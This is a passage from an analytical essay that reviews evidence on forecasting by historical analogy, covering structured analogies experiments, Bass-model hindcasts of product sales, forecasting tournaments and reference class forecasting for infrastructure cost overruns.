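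Even a justification that comes after the decision can be sincere, because people's conclusions also affect which comparisons seem apt to them. In 1999 research on jury decisions, which Bolton cites, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon found that participants' ratings of the analogies shifted in favor of their verdict as they reached it. Someone who believes that a technology will succeed may therefore find the internet a better match than a skeptic does, without having searched for a convenient case.

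People can also choose a comparison because it is both vivid and convenient. Munich and Vietnam were among the precedents Americans knew best in 1991, which helps explain why they came up. Ideology could then influence which one a member of Congress found persuasive. Similarly, almost everyone who forecasts technology knows the story of the internet. An enthusiast can cite its growth after 1995, and a skeptic can cite the crash of internet stocks that began in 2000.

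The evidence about the incentive to cherry-pick is better. Blair and colleagues ran three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans, some of whom read that a president had used a historical analogy to justify a foreign policy decision. On average, the analogy raised belief that the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, compared with no analogy. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert assessments, worked about as well, and most earlier studies of political analogies had found weak effects or none. So people who want to persuade an audience have something to gain from a good analogy, but the experiments didn't measure how many of them choose one dishonestly.

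The indirect evidence suggests that people often choose convenient comparisons when they argue in public for a position they already hold. The evidence that they do this deliberately is much weaker, because careless recall and sincere bias can produce the same choices. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking forecasters to list relevant past cases before they know which technology they will be forecasting, then checking whether the cases they later cite come from that list.

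### Does a formal procedure prevent it?

Green and Armstrong's structured analogies method divides the work between experts and an administrator, which should make it harder for any one person to steer the result. But when they later applied the method to what they called the "global warming alarm", they assembled the cases themselves.

They treated concern about climate change as one of many alarms about disasters caused by people, and asked how earlier alarms had turned out. They settled on 26 cases and judged that none of the forecasts behind them was correct. The comparison implied that the warnings about climate change would also fail.

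The result depends heavily on the choice of class. Calling something an "alarm" already suggests that it is exaggerated, and someone who accepts the warnings could instead choose past predictions that rested on well-established physics. Green and Armstrong had also concluded beforehand that the concern was the product of a political movement. So the same people who held a view on the question also defined the class, chose the cases and judged the outcomes. They may have acted in good faith, but the procedure did not guard against their preferences. A fixed rule for combining the cases couldn't have helped, since any sensible rule gives the same forecast when every case has the same outcome.

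Green and Armstrong did have criteria for including a case, and they published their list so that others could suggest alarms they had missed. That makes omissions easier to spot, but it doesn't show that climate change belongs in the same class as the alarms on the list. The fate of unrelated alarms is also poor evidence about how much greenhouse gases will warm the planet.

A stricter version would have one group write the criteria, a second search for every case that meets them, and a third code the outcomes without knowing what the forecast was about. Asking a neutral panel of experts for analogies would be easier, but experts usually recall only a few, and these are likely to be famous.

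## Experiments that pit analogies against other kinds of judgment

Green and Armstrong designed structured analogies because they suspected that people stop searching for past cases once they find one that supports their forecast. In their example, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery planned for Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site only with Milford Haven, a British oil port. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

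Their method has five steps:

1. *Describe the target.* An administrator writes a short, accurate account of the situation, with advice from unbiased experts or from experts with opposing biases, and lists the possible outcomes where feasible.
2. *Choose the experts.* The administrator recruits at least five people who are likely to know of similar situations.
3. *List past cases.* Each expert describes as many as possible, without yet considering how similar they are to the target.
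4. *Rate the cases.* The expert notes similarities and differences, scores each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the possible outcome of the target that is closest to what happened in that case.
5. *Derive the forecast.* The administrator applies a rule chosen in advance.

Green and Armstrong reproduce a completed questionnaire in which an expert considers a hostile bid for a telecommunications company. The expert recalls a bank takeover and rates its similarity at 8, a merger of government agencies at 4, and a merger of two facilities at 3. The bank takeover corresponds to a bid that succeeds at about the price offered. The other two correspond to a much higher price and to a sale of the mobile phone business alone. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast, so the administrator would disregard the other two cases and forecast a takeover at about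 the price offered.

### Eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong found very few earlier tests of forecasting by analogy. In a 1993 test, researchers used similar past promotions to forecast the results of sales promotions for two products, and did no better than an experienced buyer. In a 1994 test, students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who first recalled similar assignments were about twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted.

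Green and Armstrong's test used eight real conflicts, including a strike threat by professional athletes and a dispute between neighboring countries over a dam. They emailed experts a description of each conflict with three to six possible outcomes, and disguised the conflicts whose outcomes someone might otherwise know. Some experts got no instructions on how to forecast, while others filled in the structured analogies questionnaire.

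| Conflict | Correct by guessing | Correct, unaided | Correct, structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telecommunications company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists' occupation of a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Athletes' pay demand | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee's grievance over a downgraded job | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Manufacturer's investment in new technology | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Appliance maker's proposal to a supermarket chain | 33% | 38% | 50% |
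| Dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts and raised the share of correct forecasts by an average of 14 percentage points across all eight. Most of that gain came from the dam dispute (42 points) and the athletes' dispute (39 points). The average gain in the other six was less than 5 points. In Green and Armstrong's test, an advantage this large would arise about 4% of the time if the method made no difference. That is reasonable evidence that the method helped with these conflicts, but eight are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

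The experts were also not split at random. The analogies questionnaire took more work and fewer people returned it, so Green and Armstrong sent out more requests for it in later rounds. Experts willing to complete the longer task may have been more careful or better informed. Some experts who received it couldn't think of any analogies, and Green and Armstrong counted their 44 forecasts as unaided. These forecasts were right 34% of the time, slightly more often than those from the rest of the unaided group, so including them did not make unaided judgment look less accurate.

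### Which parts of the procedure helped

After listing and rating their cases, the experts also made their own forecasts, and 42% were correct. That was 10 percentage points better than unaided experts and 4 points worse than the administrator's rule. The rule helped when experts went against their own analogies. In 22 such forecasts, the experts were right 25% of the time, and the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

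The 10-point gain is probably the best estimate of what thinking about past cases contributed, but some of it may come from spending more time on the problem. Experts who worked alone on the analogies typically took half an hour. A fairer comparison would give the unaided experts an equally demanding task, such as listing each side's interests and options.

Experts who recalled only one analogy were right 38% of the time, compared with 56% for those who recalled two or more. Combining analogies can't explain the difference, because the rule uses only the highest-rated one. Experts who recall several analogies may have a better chance of finding a close match, or they may know more about such conflicts.

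Green and Armstrong also tried four rules that used all 210 analogies, and accuracy fell to about 40%. The simple model in which averaging past cases beats relying on one assumes that the cases are equally relevant, but these experts had listed every case they could think of, including poor matches. Outcomes such as "strike" and "no strike" also can't be averaged the way sales figures can.

Firsthand knowledge of the past case seemed to help too. Forecasts were correct 49% of the time when the expert or someone close to them had lived through it, and 37% when the expert knew of it from other sources. Green and Armstrong emphasize a figure of 60%, which is for experts who recalled at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. That figure is based on 23 forecasts, or about three per conflict. Even if all 23 were independent, the margin of error would be about 20 points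 in either direction. Green and Armstrong also compared accuracy across several subgroups, and the best of several results tends to overstate the true figure.

General experience did not help. Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less, and experts who rated themselves highly on similar conflicts did worse than those who rated themselves low. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also found no apparent benefit from expertise, although the experts he consulted had expected to outperform students whatever the method. Someone applying the procedure to a new technology might therefore do better recruiting people who worked on several earlier launches than people with senior titles.

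### Analogies combined with discussion

Two later studies used a simpler version called *semi-structured analogies*, in which experts list and rate past cases but then make the forecast themselves. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) applied it to two government programs in a European Union country. One gave university students up to €400 toward a laptop. The other offered parents training in internet safety, a certification exam and two months of broadband.

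Fifty-five of the 300 invited experts took part. Twenty forecast unaided, 20 used semi-structured analogies, and 10 went through two rounds of the Delphi method. The remaining five met in a restaurant for three hours and agreed on joint forecasts. The table gives the average error of each method as a percentage of the actual result.

| What the experts forecast | Actual result | Unaided | Analogies | Delphi | Discussion group |
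|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who bought a laptop | 87% | 12% | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| Weeks until half of students took part | 3.5 | 214% | 146% | 111% | 71% |
| Parents who completed training | 52% | 47% | 41% | 27% | 5% |
| Parents who were certified | 31% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 36% |
| Parents who took the broadband offer | 15% | 146% | 191% | 167% | 100% |
| Average | | 95% | 87% | 69% | 43% |

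Compared with unaided judgment, the average error was 8.4% lower with analogies, 27% lower with Delphi and 54.4% lower in the discussion group. The advantage of analogies depends on one question, which asked how many weeks it would take for half of the students to take part. Without that question, the average error would be 65% for unaided experts and 72% for those who used analogies. This was a weak test of analogies because the experts recalled only about one each, and according to Green and Armstrong's evidence, the method works best when people recall several.

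The Delphi results show how much two groups can differ by chance or in ability. Delphi participants made their first-round forecasts unaided, as the 20 unaided experts did, but their average error in that round was about 76%, a fifth lower than the unaided group's 95%. Nearly three-quarters of Delphi's advantage was therefore present before anyone saw feedback. If two groups using the same method can differ by a fifth, a difference of 8.4% between groups using different methods is weak evidence that one method is more accurate.

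The discussion group's large advantage has several possible causes. All five members ranked high on the study's index of expertise, while fewer than half of the unaided experts did. Before the discussion, the members used semi-structured analogies individually, and their average error was about 64%. They then pooled their cases, which gave them three analogies for the laptop program and four for the parents' program, and agreed on forecasts with an average error of 43%.

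The comparison also favors the discussion group because it measures the error of one joint forecast against the average error of individuals. Suppose the true figure is 52% and two people guess 42% and 62%. Each is wrong by 10 points, but the average of their guesses is right. Averaging the 20 unaided forecasts for each question would probably have reduced their error too, without discussion or analogies.

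No group discussed the questions without using analogies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of analogies. Nikolopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and suggest testing such a group in future research. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration, though they let the experts decide how to collaborate. Experts who discussed the analogies with others were right 42% of the time, compared with 44% for those who worked alone.

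Litsiou, Polychronakis and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with business students in *Relative performance of judgmental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*. The students read a disguised description of a past European space mission and answered three questions about it. Everyone correctly predicted that the probe would take close-up images and would not find water, so the methods could be compared only on the third question, how fully the mission would achieve its five scientific objectives. That question had five possible answers, so random guesses would be right 20% of the time.

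On that question, 23% of unaided forecasts were correct, compared with 27% of those made with semi-structured analogies and 57% of those made by discussion groups. These percentages match 12 correct answers out of 53, 12 out of 44, and 4 out of 7. If those are the underlying counts, students gave the same number of correct answers with analogies as without them, and the percentage rose only because fewer students took part in the analogies round.

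The same students used all three methods in the same order. They spent five minutes on unaided forecasts and, two days later, 15 minutes on analogies. At least seven days after the start, they met in groups with laptops and internet access. By then they had seen the questions twice and had far more time to think, so their improvement may have had little to do with analogies. The number of participants is also unclear. The published abstract gives 69, the size of the class, while the accepted manuscript by Litsiou and colleagues gives 55 in its abstract and 53 in its account of the experiment.

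Neither study changes the estimate from the eight conflicts much. Both suggest that a group of informed people who share several past cases can forecast better than individuals working alone, but the sharing, the discussion or the choice of people could each explain the improvement.

### A few familiar cases against many

The experiments so far compare analogies with unaided judgment. Lovallo and colleagues asked how many analogies to use, first in a study of private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies hoping to sell them at a profit. The researchers found that a reference class performed better than a few analogies the investors already knew.

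*Taking the “outside view”*, an article by the consulting firm McKinsey, describes an exercise in which investors first forecast the return on a current investment by working through its plan step by step. Their median estimate was about 50%. They then filled in a table comparing the investment with categories of similar ones. Their estimate was more than double the return on the most similar investments. A secondhand account, Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, adds that the investors promptly lowered their forecasts when someone pointed out their optimism.

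A gap this large suggests that the investors expected their own deal to be exceptional. They may have been right, because good investors may choose better deals than average. To check, we would need the investment's eventual return, which McKinsey does not give.

In their second study, Lovallo and colleagues forecast the box-office revenue of films. Lovallo describes the method in a McKinsey podcast, *How to take the ‘outside view’*. The researchers assembled a reference class of 40 films by genre, actors and story line. Participants saw only a poster and a sentence or two about a film, and rated how similar it was to those in the class. The researchers then added the ratings to a statistical model that already used facts such as the film's budget. Lovallo gives the average error as 25%.

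Lovallo and colleagues found that this method, similarity-based forecasting, produced better forecasts than ordinary regression models, which estimate revenue from measured features of a film. The result suggests that people notice relevant similarities that a list of features leaves out. Similarity also plays a smaller role in this method than in an anchor-year claim. The ratings adjust a forecast that draws on many films, so one misleading resemblance has only a limited effect.

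Lovallo also compares the 25% error with the 100% average error that a studio head reported for himself. That comparison is much weaker because it relies on one executive's recollection. The executive's example was a film that he expected to earn $100 million but that earned $50 million or $150 million, a miss of 50% of the forecast. He told Lovallo that he sometimes based a forecast on one past film and never on more than two. He still declined the offer of help because he didn't want evidence that he should have chosen different films.

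### Comparison classes in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments provide far more data than these experiments. Thousands of people answer the same questions about real events, and organizers score their probabilities once the outcomes are known. In its training module, the Good Judgment Project told forecasters to look for *comparison classes*, another name for reference classes. In each of four years, the trained forecasters' errors were 6% to 12% lower than those of the untrained ones.

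In the project's first year, some forecasters took a course that covered comparison classes, while others learned to question assumptions and think through best and worst cases. The first group improved by 10% and the second by 11%. Either course may have helped mainly by making people think more carefully, so comparison classes may not have been responsible for the first group's improvement.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to say they had used a comparison class, and those who ticked it more often tended to be more accurate. But people are poor at reporting how they reached a judgment, so Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, studied the explanations that forecasters had written at the time. They trained a program on 200 explanations, half of which contained a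 comparison class, to estimate how likely any other explanation was to contain one.

Karvetski and colleagues applied the program to two sets of forecasts. The average score for comparison classes had a correlation of 0.18 with accuracy among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, and 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project. The scores therefore account for about 3% and 10% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. In the project's fourth year, the ticked boxes had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the program's scores.

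These correlations don't show that comparison classes made people more accurate. Longer explanations got higher scores, for example, and better forecasters tended to write more. Comparison classes predicted accuracy better than length did, but so did a habit of weighing opposing views, which correlated with accuracy at 0.20 and 0.28 in the two sets. A diligent forecaster probably does all of these things, so it's hard to tell which one matters.

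A comparison class in a tournament is also often simpler than a historical analogy. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between June and September 2019. Karvetski and colleagues describe a forecaster who took an outside view by noting that the last known launch was in 2017. That forecaster could use North Korea's own launch record. Someone forecasting a new technology has no such record and must use one from a different technology, which again raises the problem of deciding which technology is similar enough.

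### How close these tests came to technology

One of Green and Armstrong's eight conflicts involved a new technology. A large manufacturer, under political pressure, was considering an expensive investment in it, and experts had to forecast how many new plants the company would commission. Experts using structured analogies were right in 3 of 8 forecasts (38%), and unaided experts were right in 5 of 14 (36%). Analogies therefore gave almost no advantage in the conflict closest to technology forecasting, although with so few forecasts the comparison could easily have missed a real advantage.

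Nikolopoulos and colleagues studied programs that concerned the use of technology, but laptops and broadband were already familiar products. The experts had to judge how people would respond to a subsidy, and half of the eligible students had responded within a month. In the 2019 tournament, only 15 of 399 questions fell under technology, including whether a serious nuclear accident would occur and whether two telecommunications companies would announce a deal. Questions stayed open for 97 days on average, whereas a forecast about home batteries might cover 20 years.

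Technology forecasters will also find it hard to reproduce the conditions under which analogies did best. Strikes and takeovers happen often enough for one expert to have lived through several. Few people have worked on several technologies that spread across a whole society, so most forecasters have read about such cases rather than experienced them, and they have read about the same few famous ones. Green and Armstrong's results suggest that secondhand cases are less useful, though they did not firmly establish this even for conflicts.

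McKinsey argues that a forecaster can find a reference class even for a groundbreaking invention such as the CT scanner. EMI, the Beatles' record company, entered the medical market with the scanner in the 1970s. Competitors with established sales networks overtook it, and it eventually left the market after losing money. In the podcast, Lovallo suggests that EMI would have seen that its chance of success was low if it had looked at earlier advances in medical devices and at companies entering a field for the first time.

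He chose that class decades later, already knowing how EMI had fared. The class is also about companies, not technologies. The scanner was a great success, and its inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, shared a Nobel Prize for it. A forecaster in the 1970s who used the poor record of new entrants to predict the future of CT scanning would have been right about EMI but wrong about the technology.

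## Tests on past data: product sales and construction projects

A new product has no sales history to extrapolate, so marketing researchers often advise companies to forecast from the sales pattern of an older product. Industry associations keep yearly sales figures for many products, and governments record how construction costs compared with budgets. Researchers can use these records to run hindcasts on dozens of cases at once, which is much harder with strikes or takeover bids.

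### Borrowing a sales curve

The standard tool is a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. It uses three numbers to describe how a new product reaches its first-time buyers:

- *m*, the market size, is the number of people who will eventually buy.
- *p*, the coefficient of innovation, is the yearly rate at which people who haven't bought yet do so regardless of what others do.
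- *q*, the coefficient of imitation, measures how strongly existing buyers encourage the rest, for example by word of mouth.

If Y people have already bought, sales run at (p + qY/m)(m − Y) a year. The first bracket is the rate at which each remaining person buys, which rises as more people own the product. The second is the number of people who haven't bought yet, which falls. If q is larger than p, sales climb to a peak and then decline. The peak comes ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch, when sales reach m(p + q)²/(4q) a year.

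Suppose the home battery has a market of 10 million households and p is 0.03. If q is 0.4, sales peak after about 6.0 years at 1.2 million a year. If q is 0.9, they peak after about 3.7 years at 2.4 million a year. A manufacturer who borrowed a q of 0.4 when the correct value was 0.9 would plan for about half the actual peak demand and expect the peak more than two years too late.

Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn write in *The Bass Model* that a company needs at least four sales figures to estimate these numbers from its own sales. They add that by the time the company has enough data to do this well, it has already made its critical investment decisions. According to *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, an online marketing guide, stable estimates require data on the takeoff and the slowdown, the events forecasters most want to predict.

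Before launch, forecasters therefore often use *guessing by analogy*. They take p and q from an older product and estimate m separately, usually from surveys or population data. This makes sense because two products can spread at the same speed through markets of very different sizes. The method resembles Kahneman and Tversky's advice to compare projects by their percentage overruns instead of their costs. The analogy supplies only the timing, whereas in the web3 forecast both the date and the billion users came from the analogy with the internet.

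### The satellite television forecast

The best-known success of guessing by analogy is a 1992 forecast of satellite television subscriptions, which Bass, Gordon and colleagues (2001) describe in *DIRECTV*. Managers judged that subscriptions would grow more like cable subscriptions in the 1980s than like color television sales in the 1960s. The forecasters combined this judgment with a survey of consumers' stated buying intentions, and later called the forecast "quite good" compared with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999.

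This is encouraging, but it covers one product and about five yearly figures, and the forecasters assessed their own work. The survey may have contributed as much to the forecast as the analogy did. Both products the managers considered as analogies had succeeded, so the analogy could help predict how fast satellite television would spread but not whether it would fail.

Other early tests were even smaller. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) notes that a 1985 study checked its method on only two data points. A 1993 forecast for high-definition television had no sales to check against, so its author compared it with other people's forecasts.

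### Forecasting 21 products from 23 older ones

Goodwin and colleagues ran a much larger test. They started with US sales records for 97 consumer electronics products and removed those with unsuitable data. This left 23 older products, including fax machines, camcorders and cordless phones, and 21 that came out after 1995, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. They estimated p and q for the older products from sales up to 1995, then used these values to forecast yearly sales of the newer ones.

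They measured error as the average yearly miss divided by the product's average yearly sales. If a product sold an average of a million units a year and the forecasts missed by an average of half a million, the error would be 50%. The table gives the averages over 210 yearly sales figures.

| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, known afterward | 13.7% |
| The best single older product, known afterward | 30.1% |
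| Average of all 23 older products | 53.3% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53.4% |
| Regression on product features | 53.8% |
| Weighted average of the three most similar | 59.4% |
| The most similar older product | 64.9% |
| One older product chosen at random | 69.3% |
| Published averages, first source | 69.0% |
| Published averages, second source | 103.1% |

Forecasts based on the most similar product were barely more accurate than those based on a product chosen at random, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers scored similarity on 13 features, such as whether a product was portable and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy it. For DVD players, the most similar product gave an error of 113%, while a random choice gave about 51% and the average of all 23 products gave 27%.

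The test forecast only 21 products, so it could have missed a modest benefit from similarity. The researchers also rated product features, such as how "compelling" each product was, after sales were known. This could have made their matching look better than it would have been before launch. On this evidence, careful matching adds little when the forecast is based on one product.

Averaging several products helped more. Most of the improvement came from the first five or six, even when the researchers picked them at random, much as the simple averaging calculation predicts. They found no strong evidence that five similar products did better than five random ones. Most methods gave errors above 100% for one product, the personal video recorder. Without it, the error was 46.8% for the five most similar products and 50.5% for all 23, so similarity may help a little once a forecaster uses several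 cases.

The 30.1% figure shows how much a perfect choice of analogy would have helped, but forecasters can't expect to reach it. Among 23 candidates, one will often fit well by luck, and nobody can identify it before the sales come in. Even with the new product's own p and q, the error was 13.7%, because real sales don't follow the Bass model's smooth curve.

The published averages came from other researchers' lists of consumer electronics products. These averages may have done badly partly because the products were older. Their sales records started on average in 1964 for one list and 1974 for the other, compared with 1979 for the 23 products.

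Goodwin and colleagues also tested whether products of the same type spread in similar ways. They used data on 54 products in five groups, including farm equipment, medical equipment and consumer electronics. After allowing for launch date, market size and the length of the sales record, they found no significant differences in p or q between the groups. Product category may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly a product will spread, even though it is a natural way to choose a comparison.

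### A change the older products couldn't reveal

Some of the error arose because newer products tended to have higher values of q, meaning that their sales sped up faster once people started buying. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have strengthened word of mouth, and cite other researchers who attribute the change to rapidly falling prices.

They estimate that q rose by 0.485 on average, after allowing for the tendency of short sales records to inflate it. This is probably too high for a typical product. In their equation the rise is smaller for longer sales records, although this effect was not statistically significant. At ten years of sales, the average for the newer products, the rise is about 0.28, which is closer to their finding that the regression method's forecasts of q were too low by 0.26 on average. In the battery example, raising q from 0.4 to 0.68 moves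 the peak from 6.0 years after launch to 4.4.

A forecaster in 1995 could not have found this change in the older products' sales, because those sales all came before it. The change is a real example of the gap d in the earlier model.

Goodwin and colleagues suggest using recent products, or adjusting q upward when using older ones. But recent products have short sales records, which make q look higher than it is, and adjusting q requires forecasting how much it will change.

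### Why real forecasts would probably be worse

In the hindcast, Goodwin and colleagues set m, the market size, by fitting the Bass model to the new product's actual sales, which no forecaster has before launch. They acknowledge that this probably makes the errors too small, and argue that it doesn't affect comparisons between methods because all of them had the same advantage. But market size was also one of the features used to find similar products and to run the regression, so those methods may have gained slightly more.

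For a new technology, market size is often the most uncertain of the three numbers. People who disagree about web3, for example, mostly disagree about whether it will ever have a billion users. The average error of about 53% was measured with the market size already known, so it is weak evidence of how well analogies would answer that question.

The older products were also relatively successful. The researchers left out those with fewer than five yearly sales figures because the Bass model is unreliable with so little data. Lilien and colleagues warn that analogies with successful products make the forecast for any new product look favorable, and that little is known about the sales patterns of products that failed. They recommend including the probability of failure in the forecast.

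Companies' ordinary forecasts are not obviously better. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1967 study of 16 firms, in which forecasts for new consumer products missed by 49% on average, and a 2002 survey that implies an error of about 60% for products that were new to the world. But those studies covered different products and may have measured error differently. The companies also had to estimate the market size themselves, so a similar error may mean their forecasts were more skillful.

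*The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, a later review by Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), compares analogies with managers' judgment and customer surveys. They conclude that no single method is likely to be accurate, because forecasting involves several different tasks, such as estimating the market size and choosing comparable products. They recommend building the forecast around a formal model and using other methods for the parts the model can't supply.

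The review also describes a newer technique, from 2009, that breaks the sales curves of many products into a few common shapes and uses those shapes to forecast another product's sales. Its developers tested it on products that already had a few years of sales. The reviewers knew of no test of it on products before launch, when forecasters depend most on analogies.

There may be better clues than a product's category to how quickly its sales will grow. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, studied the time between a product's development and its launch. Products that took longer to reach the market tended to have a lower p and a later sales peak, and using this delay improved forecasts early in a product's life. A company knows the delay by the launch date, so it could use this information to adjust the values it borrows from older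 products.

### Reference classes for construction projects

A borrowed sales curve usually gives a single forecast, with no range around it. The 2014 review found that research on new products deals almost entirely with such forecasts. Road and railway planners have made more use of the full range of past outcomes, through a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. Flyvbjerg reduces Kahneman and Tversky's correction to three steps: choose a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

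In practice, planners often carry out the third step by adding a percentage, called an *uplift*, to their cost estimate. The UK Department for Transport adopted this method in 2004. Its uplifts depend on the type of project and on how much risk of going over budget the funder will accept:

| Accepted risk of going over budget | Uplift for roads | Uplift for rail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
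| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

The road figures come from 172 completed projects. Based on these figures, a road estimated to cost £100 million would need a budget of £132 million to have an 80% chance of staying within it.

Planners first used the uplifts in October 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added £64 million for risk and optimism. Consultants for the Scottish Parliament used the rail uplifts to calculate that the project needed £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. They thought these figures might be too low because the project was still at an early stage.

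This method starts from a detailed estimate for the project and corrects it for the usual error in such estimates. Most technology forecasts lack this advantage. Someone forecasting how many people will use a new technology in 20 years rarely has a comparable estimate to correct, or a record of how far off similar estimates were.

### How accurate are the corrected estimates?

Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, tested the method on 18 road projects. They left out one project at a time, calculated uplifts from the other 17, and checked whether these would have covered the cost of the omitted project. The uplift meant to cover the cost half the time did so in 9 of 18 cases, and the one meant to cover it 80% of the time did so in 14. They concluded that the reference class was robust.

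But the calculation guarantees the first result. If the missing project has one of the nine smallest overruns, the median of the other 17 must be larger than its overrun, and if it has one of the nine largest, the median must be smaller. Any 18 different numbers would therefore give 9 out of 18. The 14 out of 18 follows from the calculation in much the same way. A real test would use earlier projects to forecast later ones.

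A class can also go out of date. In Hong Kong, cost estimates improved around 1993, when the government introduced a formal way to assess risks, so the researchers excluded older projects from the class. The same thing may have happened in Britain. In 2012, a Department for Transport official told the researchers that costs were now under control and the uplifts were too high compared with actual costs.

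Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, compared methods used on real Australian projects. A state road authority used a hybrid method. It based its risk allowances on past performance and checked estimates against historical data, but it chose the allowances from fixed ranges. A negative average in the table means projects cost less than estimated.

| Method | Projects | Average error | Standard deviation |
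|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid using past projects | 36 | −9.7% | 14.5% |
| Conventional fixed allowance | 38 | +3.9% | 10.1% |
| Separate estimate of each risk | 11 | −3.5% | 6.0% |

Liu and colleagues view the hybrid result fairly favorably, because earlier studies of infrastructure found an average overrun of about 35%, and most funders prefer to come in under budget. But the hybrid estimates were the least accurate forecasts. Combining each method's average error with its spread gives a typical error of about 17% for the hybrid method, 11% for the conventional one and 7% for the method that estimated each risk separately.

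This counts against the hybrid method, but the groups of projects were too different for a fair comparison. The hybrid group consisted of roads built by one authority, and the 11 projects with separate risk estimates were water projects. The conventional figures came from a survey that only about a fifth of the managers answered. Managers were also told to use the revised budget if the client had agreed to the change, which would make their original estimates look more accurate.

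Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) report more favorable results in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*. On data from real projects, reference class forecasting predicted both cost and time more accurately than two common alternatives, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management. Monte Carlo simulation generates many possible versions of a project from ranges for the cost and duration of its parts. Earned value management estimates the final cost and finishing date from the work completed so far.

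This and the study of 52 projects by Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam are reasonable evidence that using past projects improves forecasts when an organization has records of comparable ones. The Australian results suggest that estimating each risk carefully can sometimes work as well or better. We can't infer much from either finding about cases where comparable projects don't exist.

### Objections to the method

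The eight2late blog post *The reference class problem and its implications for project management* (2010) argues that the method still has the reference class problem, because planners decide which projects count as similar. It adds that Monte Carlo simulations have the same weakness when their ranges come from past projects.

A government that fixes the classes in advance, as the UK did for roads and rail, still has to decide how broad to make them. Hong Kong's road projects exceeded their early estimates by 11% on average, compared with 20% for 863 road projects in an international database. The difference was not statistically significant, so a planner in Hong Kong can't tell from these data whether to use the small local class or the large international one.

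People may also misstate costs on purpose. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2009), Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo distinguish honest optimism from deliberate underestimation to win approval. The Sydney Opera House cost 1,400% more than its published budget. According to the architect's son, politicians had announced only one-eighth of the real budget, which the project exceeded by 100%.

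Past overruns therefore reflect the promoters' incentives as well as the difficulty of forecasting. If promoters know that the government will add 40% to their estimate, they could submit a lower one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend that promoters share the cost of overruns, which would give them a reason to be accurate. Adding to estimates could also raise costs, since contractors may spend a generous budget simply because it is available.

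New technology also widens the range of outcomes. The UK guidance gave uplifts of 10% to 200% for information technology projects, with no probability distribution within that range. In a RAND study that Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, 44 pioneering chemical plants cost on average more than twice their initial estimates. A year after opening, about half were producing less than 75% of their planned output.

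Cost forecasts for ordinary chemical plants were more accurate, so a forecast that used those plants as the reference class would have underestimated the cost of the pioneering plants. Other pioneering projects would have been a better reference class. This is close to Hanson's suggestion to look at past predictions about things that seemed unprecedented. Such a class could help predict the cost of building a first-of-its-kind plant, but not whether people will want what the plant makes.

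### Letting an algorithm choose the class

With enough past cases, a computer can choose the reference class by a fixed rule, and researchers can test which rule works best. Theising (2024) did this in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, using records of 21,808 US companies from 1950 to 2019. Theising wanted to forecast the whole distribution of a company's sales growth over the next one to ten years.

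For each company, the algorithm ranks past company records on measures such as profit margin, size and recent sales growth. It selects the records whose ranks are closest to the company's own and uses the growth that followed as the forecast. The most successful versions first combine many measures into two or three.

Theising tested calibration by checking where each company's actual growth fell within its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are well calibrated, 10% of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth, half below the median, and so on. The table shows the average gap between the actual and ideal shares, in percentage points, across nine points in the distribution.

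| Forecast length | All companies | Same industry | Best single measure | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 3 years | 1.03 | 1.58 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 5 years | 1.59 | 2.37 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 10 years | 3.16 | 2.85 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The best combinations reduced the calibration error by 38% to 71% compared with the best single measure. For every period except ten years, comparing companies within the same industry, as many analysts would do first, did worse than using all companies. This fits Goodwin and colleagues' finding that product categories are of little use for predicting how products spread.

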